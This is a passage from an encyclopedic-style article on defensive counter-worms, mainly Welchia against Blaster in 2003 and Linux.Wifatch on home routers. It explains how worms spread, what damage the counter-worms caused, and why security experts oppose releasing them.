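# Counter-worms: Welchia, Wifatch, Hajime and the case against defensive self-propagation

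## Worms, botnets and the idea of a counter-worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without a person's help. Most worms are malware, meaning software that works against the people whose machines it runs on. A counter-worm is a worm released to remove, block or pre-empt other malware. Like the malware it targets, it spreads by breaking into machines without their owners' consent. It is also called a "good worm", "anti-worm" or "white worm". Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, preferred "white" to "good" because a machine's owner may not think the worm has done any good.

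The best-known counter-worms are Welchia, which installed a Microsoft patch on Windows computers in 2003, and Linux.Wifatch and Hajime, which spread among home routers and similar devices in the 2010s. Security specialists have mostly been hostile to the idea, but people keep proposing it. Weaver and Ellis, who wanted their colleagues to drop it altogether, complained that it came up about once a year.

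### How a worm spreads

A worm first has to find a machine to infect. The simplest method is scanning, which means sending probes to many network addresses, in order or at random, to see which answer. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, spread this way. *“Code Red” Worm Exploiting Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL*, an advisory from CERT/CC, the emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that each infected server probed random addresses on port 80, the port web servers normally use. Scanning is wasteful and conspicuous because most probes reach nothing useful. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes several refinements. A worm can favour nearby addresses, so that a single copy that gets past a firewall can reach everything behind it. It can also carry a list of targets that its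 author prepared in advance, or read the addresses of other machines from files on the one it has just infected.

The worm then needs an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to gain control of a machine. Code Red used a buffer overflow. It sent a web request too long for the space the server had reserved, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory in a way that made the server run the attacker's instructions. The body of the worm may travel with the exploit or follow separately. Blaster, the worm that Welchia later tried to remove, made the victim machine connect back to the attacking one and download the rest.

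The copy then has to start running. An email worm waits for somebody to open an attachment, which can take days. A worm that exploits an always-on service starts at once, which is why it can spread so fast. Each new copy begins its own scan, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially at first. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Such a worm is also hard to recall, because once every infected machine is sending out copies, taking the first one off the network does little to stop the spread.

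### Botnets and command channels

A worm's payload is whatever it does besides spreading. Weaver and colleagues found that worms most commonly had no payload, or one that did not work, though the traffic from such worms still did damage. The payload that matters most for the later cases is remote control. A botnet is a set of compromised machines that one operator can command. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver write in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that the operator can use it to flood other people's servers until they fail, and to steal or corrupt large amounts of information.

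To use a botnet, the operator needs a command channel, a route by which instructions or new code reach the machines. Early channels were crude. Weaver and colleagues mention a worm called Sonic that fetched new code from web sites, and another, Hybris, that also checked internet newsgroups and verified each new module cryptographically before running it. That check relies on a signing key, a secret number needed to issue commands that the machines will accept. The virus researcher Szor points out that a command channel lets the operator launch a worm with one exploit and supply others after the first day. The author of a counter-worm could use the same channel to correct mistakes after release, but anyone else who obtained the signing key could also control the machines.

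### Two kinds of target

On personal computers and ordinary servers, the remedy for a worm is usually a patch, a software change that closes the flaw. The patch often exists before the worm does. Microsoft published the one that blocked Code Red a month before the outbreak, according to eWeek's *Code Red Is Old Hat*. Neglect explains part of the delay in installing patches, but Weaver and colleagues also give a sound reason for waiting. A patch can break other programs, so many organisations test several together and install them all at once. A machine may therefore be unpatched through neglect or caution, and a worm arriving from outside has no way to distinguish the two.

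Home routers and network cameras are small computers too, but hardly anyone thinks of them that way, and few owners ever install new software on them. Many models left the factory with Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely, open to the whole internet, and with the same user name and password on every unit. A worm can get in without a clever exploit by trying a short list of factory passwords until one works. Server administrators had long known that Telnet was a risk. A notice from CISA (2007), the American cybersecurity agency, advised those running one make of server to switch Telnet off or at least block access to it from untrusted networks, but people who bought cameras had no administrator to read such notices.

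The two kinds of target also differ in what survives a restart, a property called persistence. The first version of Code Red existed only in a server's working memory, and Moore and colleagues observed that a restart removed it, though the server could soon be reinfected. The patch went onto the disk and survived restarts. Many routers and cameras keep their permanent software in storage that ordinary programs do not alter, and load it afresh each time they start. A power cut therefore erases malware in working memory, along with any repair made there. The device comes back with Telnet open and the factory password in place, so the next worm that finds it can infect it again.

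### The attraction

The case for a counter-worm begins with the harm that a compromised machine does to people other than its owner. It scans, floods and infects their machines, and they have no good way to make it stop. Bellovin (2001) joined an exchange on a network operators' mailing list, *Code Red 2 cleanup; reporting*, in which an administrator described spending nearly two days convincing the manager of one server that the server was attacking machines all over the company. Another server described in the exchange began broadcasting a worm of the Code Red type 20 minutes after a firewall was opened to it, although well-paid consultants had sworn that they had patched it.

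Those machines had managers, but others had none and stayed infected for years. Lecture slides from ICIR (2005), an internet research centre in Berkeley, show Code Red still circulating long after 2001. They attribute the cleanup of 80 per cent of the machines infected with its successor, Code Red II, to the onset of Blaster in 2003. Presumably the owners checked their machines only because the new infection caused them more trouble.

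A counter-worm does not depend on any of these people. It enters through the same flaw the malware used, so nobody has to find the machine's owner or persuade them to do anything. Each machine it reaches spreads further copies, so the repair can in principle grow as fast as the attack, which no telephone campaign can do. eWeek, reporting on Welchia, wrote that proponents thought such worms would make up for people who fail to patch.

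Weaver and Ellis reply that an organisation that wants its machines repaired quickly can install patch-management software. The software pushes updates to every enrolled computer without breaking in, and it can be faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for its targets. This seems decisive for a company's own network. The counter-worm, however, is meant for machines whose owners have not enrolled them in anything and never will. Patch management does not reach those machines, which makes a counter-worm most attractive for them, but their owners' consent is also the hardest to get.

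Some advocates wanted counter-worms to be released officially. Cyrus Peikari, a physician who ran a security company, argued that someone needed to "immunize the Internet as a whole", and proposed a governing body that would release cleaning worms after an outbreak, much as health authorities distribute vaccines. Barber, who reports the proposal in *Cheese Worm*, objected that by the time such a body had written, reviewed and released its worm, the malicious one would have infected most of the machines it could. The comparison with vaccination is also too favorable to counter-worms, because most vaccines do not spread from one patient to the next and patients can generally refuse them.

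Seltzer (2008), in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, called releasing counter-worms illegal and immoral, though he saw some force in the argument for them. He was writing about researchers at TippingPoint who had gained control of a large botnet but, fearing liability, declined to shut down the malicious program on other people's computers. He agreed with their decision but also thought it wrong to leave those computers able to attack innocent third parties, and he admitted that he did not know how to resolve the problem.

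### Forerunners

The earliest program that anyone compares to a counter-worm is Reaper, which was written in response to a program called Creeper. Bob Thomas, at the American research firm BBN, wrote Creeper in 1971 to demonstrate that a running program could move between computers on the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Creeper printed a message inviting people to catch it and moved on. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson altered Creeper so that it sometimes left a copy behind, saw that a faulty program of that sort might replicate forever, and wrote Reaper to find the copies and terminate them.

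In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson says that at most 28 machines could have hosted Creeper. Their operators were collaborators who had given permission, and both programs travelled through a facility installed for the purpose, so neither had to break in. Reaper had to know when its job was finished, which Tomlinson called a problem, but with so few hosts it could keep a list. Kopriva, who checked the legend against its sources in *50 years of malware?* (2021), is willing to call Reaper the first program of its kind. Reaper ran and nobody reported harm, but it is a weak precedent for entering strangers' machines. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could clean up the internet, Tomlinson thought for what he estimated was 45 seconds and said it was not practical.

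Barber recounts that in 1998 Max Butler, then an FBI informant, released one of the first counter-worms to be used without permission. He sent it into American military and defence networks to remove another worm and patch the flaw that worm had exploited. His worm also installed back doors, hidden entrances for later use, on the systems it repaired, and Butler went to prison.

Cheese seems to have been more innocent. *Cheese Worm* (Lee, 2001) dates it to about 14 May 2001. It followed Lion, a worm that attacked Linux servers through a flaw in BIND, the software that looks up internet names. According to Computerworld's *New worm tries to fix infected Linux systems*, Lion stole passwords, hid hacking tools on the machine and left it open to attack at port 10008. Anyone who connected there got a command line with full control. Cheese scanned for that open port and entered through it. It copied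 itself to the machine, deleted every line in the list of network services that would start such a command line, restarted the service, and began scanning for the next machine. In a comment in the code, the author claimed to have written it "to try and do some good".

Cheese only partly secured the machines it reached. It closed the back door that Lion had opened, as LinuxSecurity's *Buffer Overflows And Network Threats Analysis* described, but the steps that Barber lists do not include repairing the flaw in BIND, so a server with the flaw remained open to Lion. Kaspersky's *Net Worm.Linux.cheese* adds that it overlooked back doors listed in a newer type of configuration file. It was also poorly targeted. In *Port 10008/tcp*, Bunter (2001) circulated a notice warning that the worm would try to run its commands on any host that accepted a connection at that port, whether or not Lion had been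 there. Administrators saw their firewall logs fill overnight with its probes. It took the name of an ordinary web server process and ran until somebody killed it. The accounts from the time do not record how many machines it cleaned. Kevin Houle of CERT/CC was more worried by the example it set, and told The Register, in *‘Friendly’ Cheese worm reveals many compromised boxes*, that it would be very easy to turn the same code to destructive use.

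Two programs written against Code Red later that year did not get as far. On 1 September 2001, a programmer using the name Herbert HexXer posted Code Green to a security mailing list. It was meant to repair systems that still had Code Red, and HexXer warned that he would accept no responsibility for damage. Markus Kern deliberately broke his program, CRClean, before posting it, according to LinuxSecurity's *Automatic patching*.

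CRClean was designed to wait on a machine for a probe from Code Red II rather than scan for targets. It would then attack the sender, remove the infection and install itself there to wait again. It would therefore have entered only machines that had just tried to infect another, and added far less traffic than Cheese. Weaver and colleagues state that it was never released, so the idea went untested. They also mention web sites that did something similar without a worm, by sending commands through Code Red II's back door to shut down the web server on infected machines.

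It is less certain whether anyone assembled and released Code Green. Weaver and Ellis list it among white worms that were written, separately from those that were released. When a flood of strange traffic arrived on 18 September 2001, some administrators suspected Code Green, but the signature looked different to those who checked, including Adams (2001), in *Code Green*. No effect of Code Green on Code Red is on record. The false alarm illustrates a burden that Code Green's author may not have considered. Defenders have to investigate a wave of break-in attempts whatever the intentions behind it.

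### Four questions for each case

These early programs differ too much to be judged as a group, and the later ones differ even more. But the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Did the fix work, and did it last? Removing an intruder is easier than closing the way in, and on a router even a successful repair may disappear at the next restart.

2. What did the spreading cost? Scanning uses other people's bandwidth and their administrators' time, and a forced restart can interrupt something important, however harmless the payload.

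3. Who could steer it or stop it? Tomlinson had a list of 28 hosts. On the open internet an author needs something else, such as an end date, a command channel or a kill switch, a built-in means of stopping every copy. Hoye (2005), in *Benign Worms*, an administrator who would not have used a worm even on his own network, called worms "by-definition uncontrolled".

4. Who had agreed to it? The owner's consent is the plainest answer, but a government or a court might also claim the authority to act. Seltzer thought that if anyone should take machines offline without their owners' consent it was a government, and then noticed that botnets do not stop at borders.

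## Welchia against Blaster, 2003

Welchia, a worm released on 18 August 2003, deleted the week-old Blaster worm from Windows computers and then downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster had used. Several antivirus companies called Welchia "Nachi".

### Blaster

Blaster used a flaw in remote procedure call (RPC), the Windows service that lets a program on one computer ask another computer to run something. An overlong message could overflow a buffer, as in Code Red's attack on Microsoft's web server, and give the attacker full control of the machine. RPC was on by default, and *Nachi to the Rescue?* (Griffith, 2004) lists Windows NT 4.0, 2000, XP and Server 2003 among the vulnerable versions, so the flaw put ordinary desktops at risk as well as servers.

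Microsoft published the patch on 16 July 2003 in bulletin MS03-026. *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks*, Donelan's slides for the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), lists advisories from CERT/CC on 17 and 31 July and from the Department of Homeland Security on 24 and 30 July. A working exploit appeared on a public mailing list on 26 July. Blaster's author copied that exploit into a worm, which broke out on 11 August, 26 days after the patch. At the worm's peak, a monitor covering about one 256th of the internet's addresses recorded probes from some 106,000 sources in a single day.

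Much of the damage was a side effect of Blaster's exploit, which crashed the RPC service, so machines restarted unexpectedly and other services on them failed. Callers to Microsoft's free helpline waited two hours. Maryland shut all its motor vehicle offices at noon while technicians cleaned the agency's network, CBS News reported.

The one attack that Blaster's author had planned did no harm. An early analysis, SANS Internet Storm Center's *RPC DCOM WORM (MSBLASTER)*, found that infected machines would start flooding windowsupdate.com, a Microsoft address for Windows updates, on 16 August. It also found a message in the code telling Bill Gates to stop making money and fix his software. Microsoft removed the address from the internet's directory of names, which left the flood without a target. Welchia appeared two days after the attack was due to start, too late to affect it.

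On 15 August, three days before Welchia appeared, a subscriber to a security mailing list suggested a worm that would use the same exploit as Blaster to disinfect machines, install the patch or at least tell the user about it, and "spread out like every worm does". Schmehl (2003), a security officer at a Texas university, firmly opposed the idea and complained that administrators would then have to explain to users that some worms were bad and others good. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat*, Neel Mehta of Internet Security Systems thought Welchia probably came from China, and said that its author had left a message to his wife and child in the code.

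### What Welchia did to a machine

Three Symantec researchers, Peter Ferrie, Frédéric Perriot and Péter Ször, took the worm apart for Virus Bulletin (2003), and Griffith recorded what it did on an infected machine. Their accounts agree on the main sequence:

1. An infected machine sent a ping, a short message that asks whether a computer is present at an address. It attacked only the addresses that answered.
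2. It sent an overlong RPC message to the computer it had found.
3. Code in that message made the victim connect back to the attacking machine and open a remote shell, a command line that the attacking machine could use.
4. Through the shell, the victim received instructions to download two files. One was the worm and the other a small file server for passing the worm on. Both had the names of genuine Windows components.
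5. The worm stopped any running program with the name msblast and deleted the file msblast.exe.
6. It checked the date and removed itself if the year was 2004.
7. If the RPC patch was missing, the worm tried to download it from Microsoft's site in the machine's language, install it and restart the machine.
8. It looked up microsoft.com to confirm that it had an internet connection, and began pinging addresses to find its next victims.

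Staff at the Chinese University of Hong Kong recorded this sequence on a honeypot, a computer they had deliberately left vulnerable. *MSBLAST.D (W32/Nachi) Worm*, which includes the log, shows that the patch protecting the machine from Blaster was installed at 15:17:39 on 19 August. The machine then restarted, and its event log resumed at 15:19:12. Ten seconds later, Welchia was sending pings from it, starting at 192.168.0.0 and working upwards through the addresses. It sent 77 pings in just over 0.8 seconds.

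Welchia's RPC exploit was less disruptive than Blaster's. It ended only the part of the service it had hijacked, so RPC kept running and the machine did not keep crashing. The worm also responded to Windows' stop command, which made it easier to remove. But owners have less reason to look for an infection when their machines no longer crash, and Welchia disguised its own services with descriptions copied from two legitimate Windows services. An author who wanted only to help would have had no obvious need for this disguise.

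Welchia also carried a second exploit, which Blaster lacked. It attacked WebDAV, an extension for editing files remotely that was enabled by default in Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server. The flaw had been public since March 2003 and had its own patch, MS03-007. Welchia did not install that patch, so a web server it entered through WebDAV stayed open to further attacks with the same exploit, including from other copies of Welchia. The analysis in Virus Bulletin describes this as a competitive advantage. Each RPC patch that Welchia installed left fewer machines for both worms to infect, but Welchia, unlike Blaster, could still infect unpatched web servers through WebDAV. The three researchers called it a "jealous worm" rather than a good one.

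The WebDAV exploit worked only on some systems set up for East Asian scripts. On a typical American installation of Windows 2000, the attack crashed the web server instead of taking it over. Welchia was meant to spread the RPC patch, but it could therefore crash the web server of an administrator who had already installed that patch in July.

Language limited the repair as well. *Virus Bulletin* lists the systems that Welchia tried to patch as those with settings for China, Korea, Japan, Taiwan or US English. Griffith gives the eight download addresses that the worm used, for Windows 2000 and XP in English, Korean and two forms of Chinese. None of them is for a Japanese package, so the attempt on Japanese machines probably failed. On a German or French machine, the worm would delete Blaster, leave the flaw open and go on to scan for others. (ITBusiness.ca reported that Welchia would install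 itself only on certain language versions, but the code analysis applies the language test to the patch alone.)

The expiry date was the only means of stopping the worm that its author built in. The idea was sensible but poorly implemented. The worm checked the date only when it started, so a computer that nobody restarted would keep attacking others into 2004. In Hong Kong the pings declined gradually after 1 January, and several thousand a day were still arriving that month. None of the analyses describes a command channel, so the author apparently could not correct the date check or slow the scan after release. Even an expiry date that worked perfectly would have let the worm run for four and a half months. Oliver Friederichs of Symantec asked in ITBusiness.ca what the owner was supposed to do in the meantime.

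### Why the pings did the damage

Welchia's ping was 92 bytes long, including 64 identical bytes of filler. At the rate in the Hong Kong log, about 93 pings a second, one infected machine used less than 70 kilobits a second. That much data would hardly affect an office network.

The trouble was the number of packets. A router, the device that passes packets from one network to another, does about as much work on a tiny packet as on a large one. An engineer posting as twig les (2003), whose network the worm had "creamed", blamed the load on the volume of tiny packets. Some routers added to the load by keeping a record of where they had sent recent packets. This saves time when traffic keeps going to the same places, but a scan keeps trying new addresses, and the router has to create and later delete an entry for each one. A contributor to NANOG's *IPSEC VPNs capable of handling worm traffic*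 recommended a forwarding method that kept no such record, for this reason.

Before a router at the far end could deliver a packet, it also had to ask which machine on its local network held the address. Welchia pinged every address in the block, so the router sent requests even for unused addresses, which got no reply. A notice on the Educause security list, which serves American universities, warned that the volume of these requests had made some local routers unstable.

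Welchia's method of choosing addresses concentrated all this inside organisations. It began with the block of 65,536 addresses that contained its own host, which one machine could scan in about 12 minutes at the Hong Kong rate. It then moved on to three nearby blocks of the same size. After these 260,000 or so addresses, it tried a block from a built-in list of 76, most of them belonging to Chinese organisations, and then 65,536 random addresses elsewhere. Blaster, by comparison, started from a completely random address 60 per cent of the time. Welchia could also keep 300 connections open at once while searching for hosts, against Blaster's 20, according to Mehta.

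Many organisations use private address ranges, such as those starting with 192.168, which do not exist on the public internet. Donelan notes that these lay next to the networks Welchia was scanning. They are mostly empty, and internal routers that have no route for a packet normally send it towards the edge of the network, so the edge routers presumably had to handle a great many undeliverable pings. Donelan's graph of this "edge effect" has a scale running up to 180,000 pings a second. Fewer than 2,000 machines scanning at the Hong Kong rate could have produced that many. Donelan adds that the usual outside monitors, which watch unused public addresses, would have detected few of the infections. This is one reason nobody has a good count of them.

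Reports from the first two days fit this explanation. Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, reported that on 19 August Symantec raised its threat rating from 2 to 4 on a scale of 5. Symantec was hearing of severe disruption on the internal networks of large enterprises and attributed it to the flood of pings. Cisco, which made many of the routers, also attributed many of its customers' problems to the 92-byte pings in *Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003). It described overworked processors and dropped traffic.

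Pearson (2003), acting director of a security centre for American research networks, passed on reports of serious network degradation from several universities, some of which had blocked pings altogether. Rowe (2003) wrote that the flood of pings had "effectively stopped all traffic" at Oakland University, though the university was also dealing with the effects of a power cut. Pearson also circulated a graph showing a sharp rise in ping replies on Abilene, the high-speed network that linked American universities, but added that something besides Welchia might have contributed.

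*RPC Overflow Vulnerability* (Bourbeau, 2003) describes an outbreak that Bourbeau managed at a company with about 2,500 machines on its main network and 300 on a second. The worm seems to have come in through an unpatched computer with remote access. It reached only a small number of workstations and routers, but Bourbeau used the case to show senior managers that a few unpatched machines could harm a whole network. Patching the other machines could keep them from catching the worm but could not protect the routers they depended on.

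Welchia's repair process also added traffic, because when the worm reached many machines in one organisation, they all tried to download the patch at the same time. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* attributes some of the network failures to this, and quotes David Perry of the security firm Trend Micro as saying that virus writers don't do quality assurance.

Blocking the pings caused problems too. A filter on all pings broke Microsoft's Active Directory, which Windows networks use to manage accounts, so Pearson advised blocking only those of 92 bytes. Watters (2003), in *Nachi WORM & ICMP floods of ICMP packets*, found that trying to discard only the worm's packets exhausted the processor of a router at an internet provider. Blocking every ping would have disabled monitoring by the provider and its customers. Some filters stayed in place long after the worm was gone. In May 2009 a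 campus engineer asked, in schilling's *Is Nachi Worm Mitigation Measure Still Necessary in Campus?*, whether it was safe to remove one that was still dropping 92-byte pings. The filter also blocked the standard Windows tools for diagnosing network faults.

### Which outages were Welchia's

News reports from August 2003 need careful reading because several disruptions overlapped. Blaster was still active, the email worm Sobig.F appeared within a day of Welchia, and a blackout had just cut power to much of Ontario and the north-eastern United States. Blaster alone caused several of the outages usually listed, including office closures in Maryland and infected computers in Ontario's emergency response system.

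The US Navy's case is the clearest, because Blaster had never infected its network. The Navy–Marine Corps Intranet had about 97,000 users, and its antivirus software could detect Blaster. Its staff were about to install Microsoft's patch, which they were still testing because earlier patches had caused problems. Welchia arrived at 3:05 p.m. on Monday 18 August. Symantec could not detect it until late that night, and by then the worm had reached thousands of machines. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that it nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs. The Navy had contained it by Wednesday morning.

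Accounts of the disruption differ. A spokesman for EDS, the contractor that ran the network, told IT World Canada that there were only intermittent delays to email and shared drives, and that individual desktops still worked. According to a press report that Weaver (2003) circulated, three quarters of the network was unusable. EDS had an obvious interest in playing down the disruption, and a Navy officer, Captain Chris Christopher, said that Welchia had "saturated" the network. But the Navy also denied that it had ever taken the network offline, so "unusable" is probably too strong.

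On the Navy's network, Welchia had no Blaster infections to remove. At best it installed, without testing, a patch that the Navy had chosen to delay and was days from installing itself. French (2003), in *Navy investigates NMCI's Welchia outbreak*, quotes an official who credited the quick containment of Welchia to the Navy's ability to push software to every workstation at once. Weaver and Ellis later recommended this kind of patch management in place of counter-worms.

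The State Department's outage came five weeks later, in September. The department checks every visa applicant against the Consular Lookout and Support System, a database of more than 12 million records. The system was unavailable from noon to nine in the evening, and American consulates could issue no visas until it returned. Officials gave different accounts of the cause. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* quoted an internal message that attributed the outage to "a virus found in the system". A spokesperson gave the same cause in Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*. But in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, another spokeswoman, Mary Swann, denied that the worm had infected the visa system and said the department had cut it off as a precaution. A CNN report that Smith forwarded to a mailing list supports her main point, as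 it says the department shut down its unclassified network for nine hours to remove Welchia.

Either way, the outage would not have happened without Welchia. According to Swann, though, the visa system went down because the department took it down, not because of the worm's traffic. The department had an intruder on its network and could not assume it was harmless. Any counter-worm, however well written, will cause a careful victim this kind of disruption.

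Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand on Tuesday 19 August, and its call centre went down. Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations* (2003) attributes this to a worm "designed to inoculate against another infection", which can only be Welchia. The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* adds that flight operations were unaffected. According to a Canadian news story that a subscriber posted to NANOG (2003), most flights that day left 25 minutes late. The attribution seems sound, but it is harder to tell how much of the delay Welchia caused, because the airline was also recovering from layoffs and from the previous week's blackout, which had all but shut down its North American flights.

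In one small case, Welchia infected cash machines at two financial institutions. The machines' maker, Diebold, confirmed the infections but would not name the institutions. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, describes it as the first confirmed case of malicious code getting inside cash machines. The infected machines, which ran a version of Windows XP, began scanning for others, and the banks' intrusion detection systems cut them off. Technicians cleaned many of them the same day. Diebold had to adapt the patch for its machines, and a technician had to visit many of them to install it. Poulsen writes that Diebold had neglected to install the patch, but a Diebold spokesman said in ATM Marketplace's *Invasion on ATM OS shut down machines in August* (2003) that the company had offered the adapted patch and the two institutions had not applied it. The worm's author is very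 unlikely to have had such machines in mind.

A less famous but perhaps more typical outage occurred in Kentucky, where Welchia reached hundreds and possibly thousands of state computers, including those for vehicle registration, Medicaid, food stamps and child support. Rodney Murphy, an official in the governor's technology office, said in CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* that the worm did nothing really harmful to a PC, but its scans could slow a workstation so much that it might as well be off.

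### What the repair was worth

Welchia also repaired some machines, but how many is unknown. Symantec estimated on 20 August that Blaster and Welchia had together infected 700,000 computers, without separating the two. Nobody seems to have counted how often Welchia found Blaster and deleted it, or how often it tried to install the patch and failed.

The deletion was simple and probably reliable against the original Blaster, as long as Welchia could get in, but it would have missed any variant that used a different file name. Getting in was not guaranteed. Weaver (2003), writing on the day Welchia appeared, pointed out that a malicious worm can close the hole it came through, even by accident. He thought Blaster did so, because a machine whose RPC service has crashed cannot be attacked through RPC again. The block was probably temporary, since restarting the machine restarted RPC along with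 Blaster, which would have reopened the hole. Weaver also objected, as Barber had, that a counter-worm arrives too late, and this objection is stronger. Blaster was slow and clumsy by the standards of the time, yet Welchia still appeared after the date of Blaster's attack.

The infection figures show no sign that Welchia made much difference to the number of Blaster infections. Blaster's activity began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak and roughly halved every 12 hours for about four days, before Welchia existed. It rose for a time when Welchia appeared, then settled at a level that lasted for months. A year later, more than 200,000 addresses were still sending Blaster's probes over a two-month period. These figures are not conclusive, because addresses move between machines and nobody knows how many machines would have stayed infected without Welchia. But if Welchia had cleaned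 most of the machines Blaster infected, the figures should show a clearer drop.

The strongest case for Welchia concerns home computers. According to Donelan's slides, patching slows over time and never reaches everyone, and telephone calls, email and press coverage had so little effect on home users that doing nothing worked as well. Microsoft's removal tool, released in January 2004, reached millions of users without visibly reducing the number of Blaster infections. Welchia patched home computers running in English, Korean or Chinese whose owners would never have installed the patch, which nobody else managed to do. The repair also lasted, because the patch stayed in place after the worm deleted itself, whereas Cheese had achieved nothing comparable two years earlier.

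Welchia behaved much worse on office networks. Many companies let their computers reach the web only through an intermediate server, or proxy. Griffith found that Welchia ignored the proxy settings, so the patch failed to download and the worm kept pinging. The concentrated scanning also hurt offices most, and they usually had someone in charge of patching already, so Welchia did the most harm to the organisations that needed it least. An author concerned only with neglected home computers could have tried to keep the worm out of corporate networks, but Welchia searched its host's own network first.

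Vincent Weafer, who ran Symantec's response team, told Naraine that Welchia was also preventing administrators from finishing the removal of Blaster. They had to disinfect machines by hand, desk by desk, on networks that the pings had made barely usable. Even the machines that Welchia had patched needed a visit, to remove Welchia.

This is also why the costs of the two worms are hard to separate. A survey of 19 research universities found that each spent an average of $299,579 over five weeks recovering from Blaster and its variants, or about $5.7 million in all. People at the time often counted Welchia as one of those variants. Trend Micro sold protection against it under the name WORM_MSBLAST.D, and the Navy's spokeswoman called it a variant of Blaster. The survey's total may well therefore include the cost of the counter-worm. The same doubt applies to a figure from Stanford, where the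 IT department valued the time spent disinfecting computers after the summer's Blaster attacks at $1.5 million, according to a student project, Stanford University's *financial costs* (2003). A technician working on a computer in late August would have looked for both worms and installed whatever was missing, so the time can't be divided between them.

Nobody had asked the computers' owners, and some did not know that the worm was meant to help them. A spokeswoman for Aliant Telecom, a Canadian company affected by Welchia, said she did not realise it was supposed to be a fix until she read about it in the paper. John Aycock, who taught a course on writing malware at the University of Calgary, saw some appeal in the idea but objected that the owners had not signed up for a repair service or given informed consent. Weaver wrote on 21 August that the Navy's outage should be "the final nail in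 the coffin" for defensive worms.

A new variant of Welchia appeared on 12 February 2004, this time to remove an email worm, Mydoom.A, and download more Microsoft patches. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) pointed out that Mydoom's author had programmed it to stop spreading that same day.

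## Linux.Wifatch on home routers, 2014–2015

Linux.Wifatch was a worm that broke into home routers, network cameras and video recorders, removed other malware from them and shut down Telnet, the service through which it usually got in. It ran for longer than Welchia and caused far less trouble. Its developers could still send it commands after release. They left a message on the devices for their owners and eventually published much of the source code.

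### Discovery and size

In November 2014 a researcher calling himself l00t_myself noticed processes on his home router from a program that was not part of its own software and had connected it to a network of other infected devices. According to Computerworld, he dismissed the program as easy to decode, complained of its "stupid coding bugs", and reported finding it on more than 13,000 other devices. Other researchers had seen it too, and some called it Reincarna, as did its creators.

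In January 2015, Symantec listed Wifatch as a Trojan that might open a back door on a router, and gave generic advice on removing it. The company monitored the worm's network from March, according to SecurityWeek (2015), and its researcher Mario Ballano described the worm publicly that autumn. Symantec (2015) reported on 1 October that Wifatch contained no code for attacking anyone, and that all its built-in routines appeared to be meant to make the devices more secure.

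Symantec estimated that the network contained tens of thousands of devices, mostly routers and cameras. About a third were in China, 16 per cent in Brazil, 9 per cent each in Mexico and India, 7 per cent each in Vietnam, Italy and Turkey, and 5 per cent each in South Korea and the United States. ARM processors accounted for 83 per cent of the devices, MIPS for 10 per cent and SH4 for 7 per cent. All three are common in small devices. Almost none of the devices used the x86 processors found in most personal computers.

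Other counts vary widely. Wifatch's developers said in February 2016 that their network fluctuated between 50,000 and 70,000 devices, and a Symantec researcher confirmed this, according to Softpedia. The Christian Science Monitor's *Your Internet router is a security risk. Here's why* had reported in December 2015 that they had entered more than 100,000 routers over the past year. IoTPOT's *REINCARNA* (2016), from a honeypot project at Yokohama National University, confirmed only a little over 10,000. These figures could all be right, since the largest is a running total, the developers' figure counts devices infected at one time, and the honeypots presumably recorded only the devices that contacted them.

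### What Wifatch did to a device

Wifatch tried a few factory-set or obvious passwords over Telnet and some other protocols, and its authors said their favourite was "password". They had written most of it in the programming language Perl, so each copy included an interpreter, the program that runs Perl code, built for the device's type of processor. This made the worm large, and The Hacker News (2016) reported that it was often too big for smaller routers.

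Once installed, Wifatch searched the device for known families of malware by their signatures and tried to remove them. This was a considerable improvement on Welchia, which had looked for one worm under one file name, but Wifatch could still miss malware that its developers had not yet seen. It also stopped the Telnet service, which kept the next intruder out, and left a message in its place. IoTPOT found that Wifatch also changed the device's password.

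Ordinary malware often locks out its rivals too, because a botnet's operator does not want to share the machines, and closing Telnet serves that purpose. Symantec viewed Wifatch more favourably because it left a message for owners, contained no attack code and had not been disguised by its author. It even included debugging messages that made it easier to analyse.

Wifatch treated Dahua's security camera recorders differently and set them to restart once a week. Ballano guessed that Wifatch could not defend these recorders properly and relied on the restart to clear malware from their memory. New malware would still have had up to a week to operate, and a recorder presumably misses some footage while it restarts. The setting had to survive each restart to work every week, so an owner who removed Wifatch by switching the recorder off and on may have kept the weekly restart without knowing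 it.

### Who could command it

Many botnets take their orders from a central server, which the police or a security company can shut down. Wifatch's command channel was peer-to-peer, so infected devices connected to one another and passed updates along. In *Uncleanable and Unkillable*, Hilt, McArdle and colleagues describe Wifatch as the first malware on routers and similar devices to work this way.

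Wifatch's network had no central server, so infected devices needed another way to tell its authors' commands from a stranger's. The authors signed their commands with a secret key, using a standard method called ECDSA, and the devices checked the signatures with a matching public key. The public key can't be used to create new signatures, so someone who took a copy of Wifatch apart could learn how it recognised commands but couldn't issue them. The authors sent their commands through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so they were hard to trace.

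The signed commands gave Wifatch's authors access to general-purpose back doors, which they could have used to make the devices flood a website or send users to fake sites. They could also update the worm's list of malware. But the design made Wifatch hard for anyone else to stop. Hilt and colleagues point out that a peer-to-peer botnet has no server to take down, so defenders must clean the devices one at a time. Wifatch's authors would have had to do the same if they had lost their key.

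### The White Team's account

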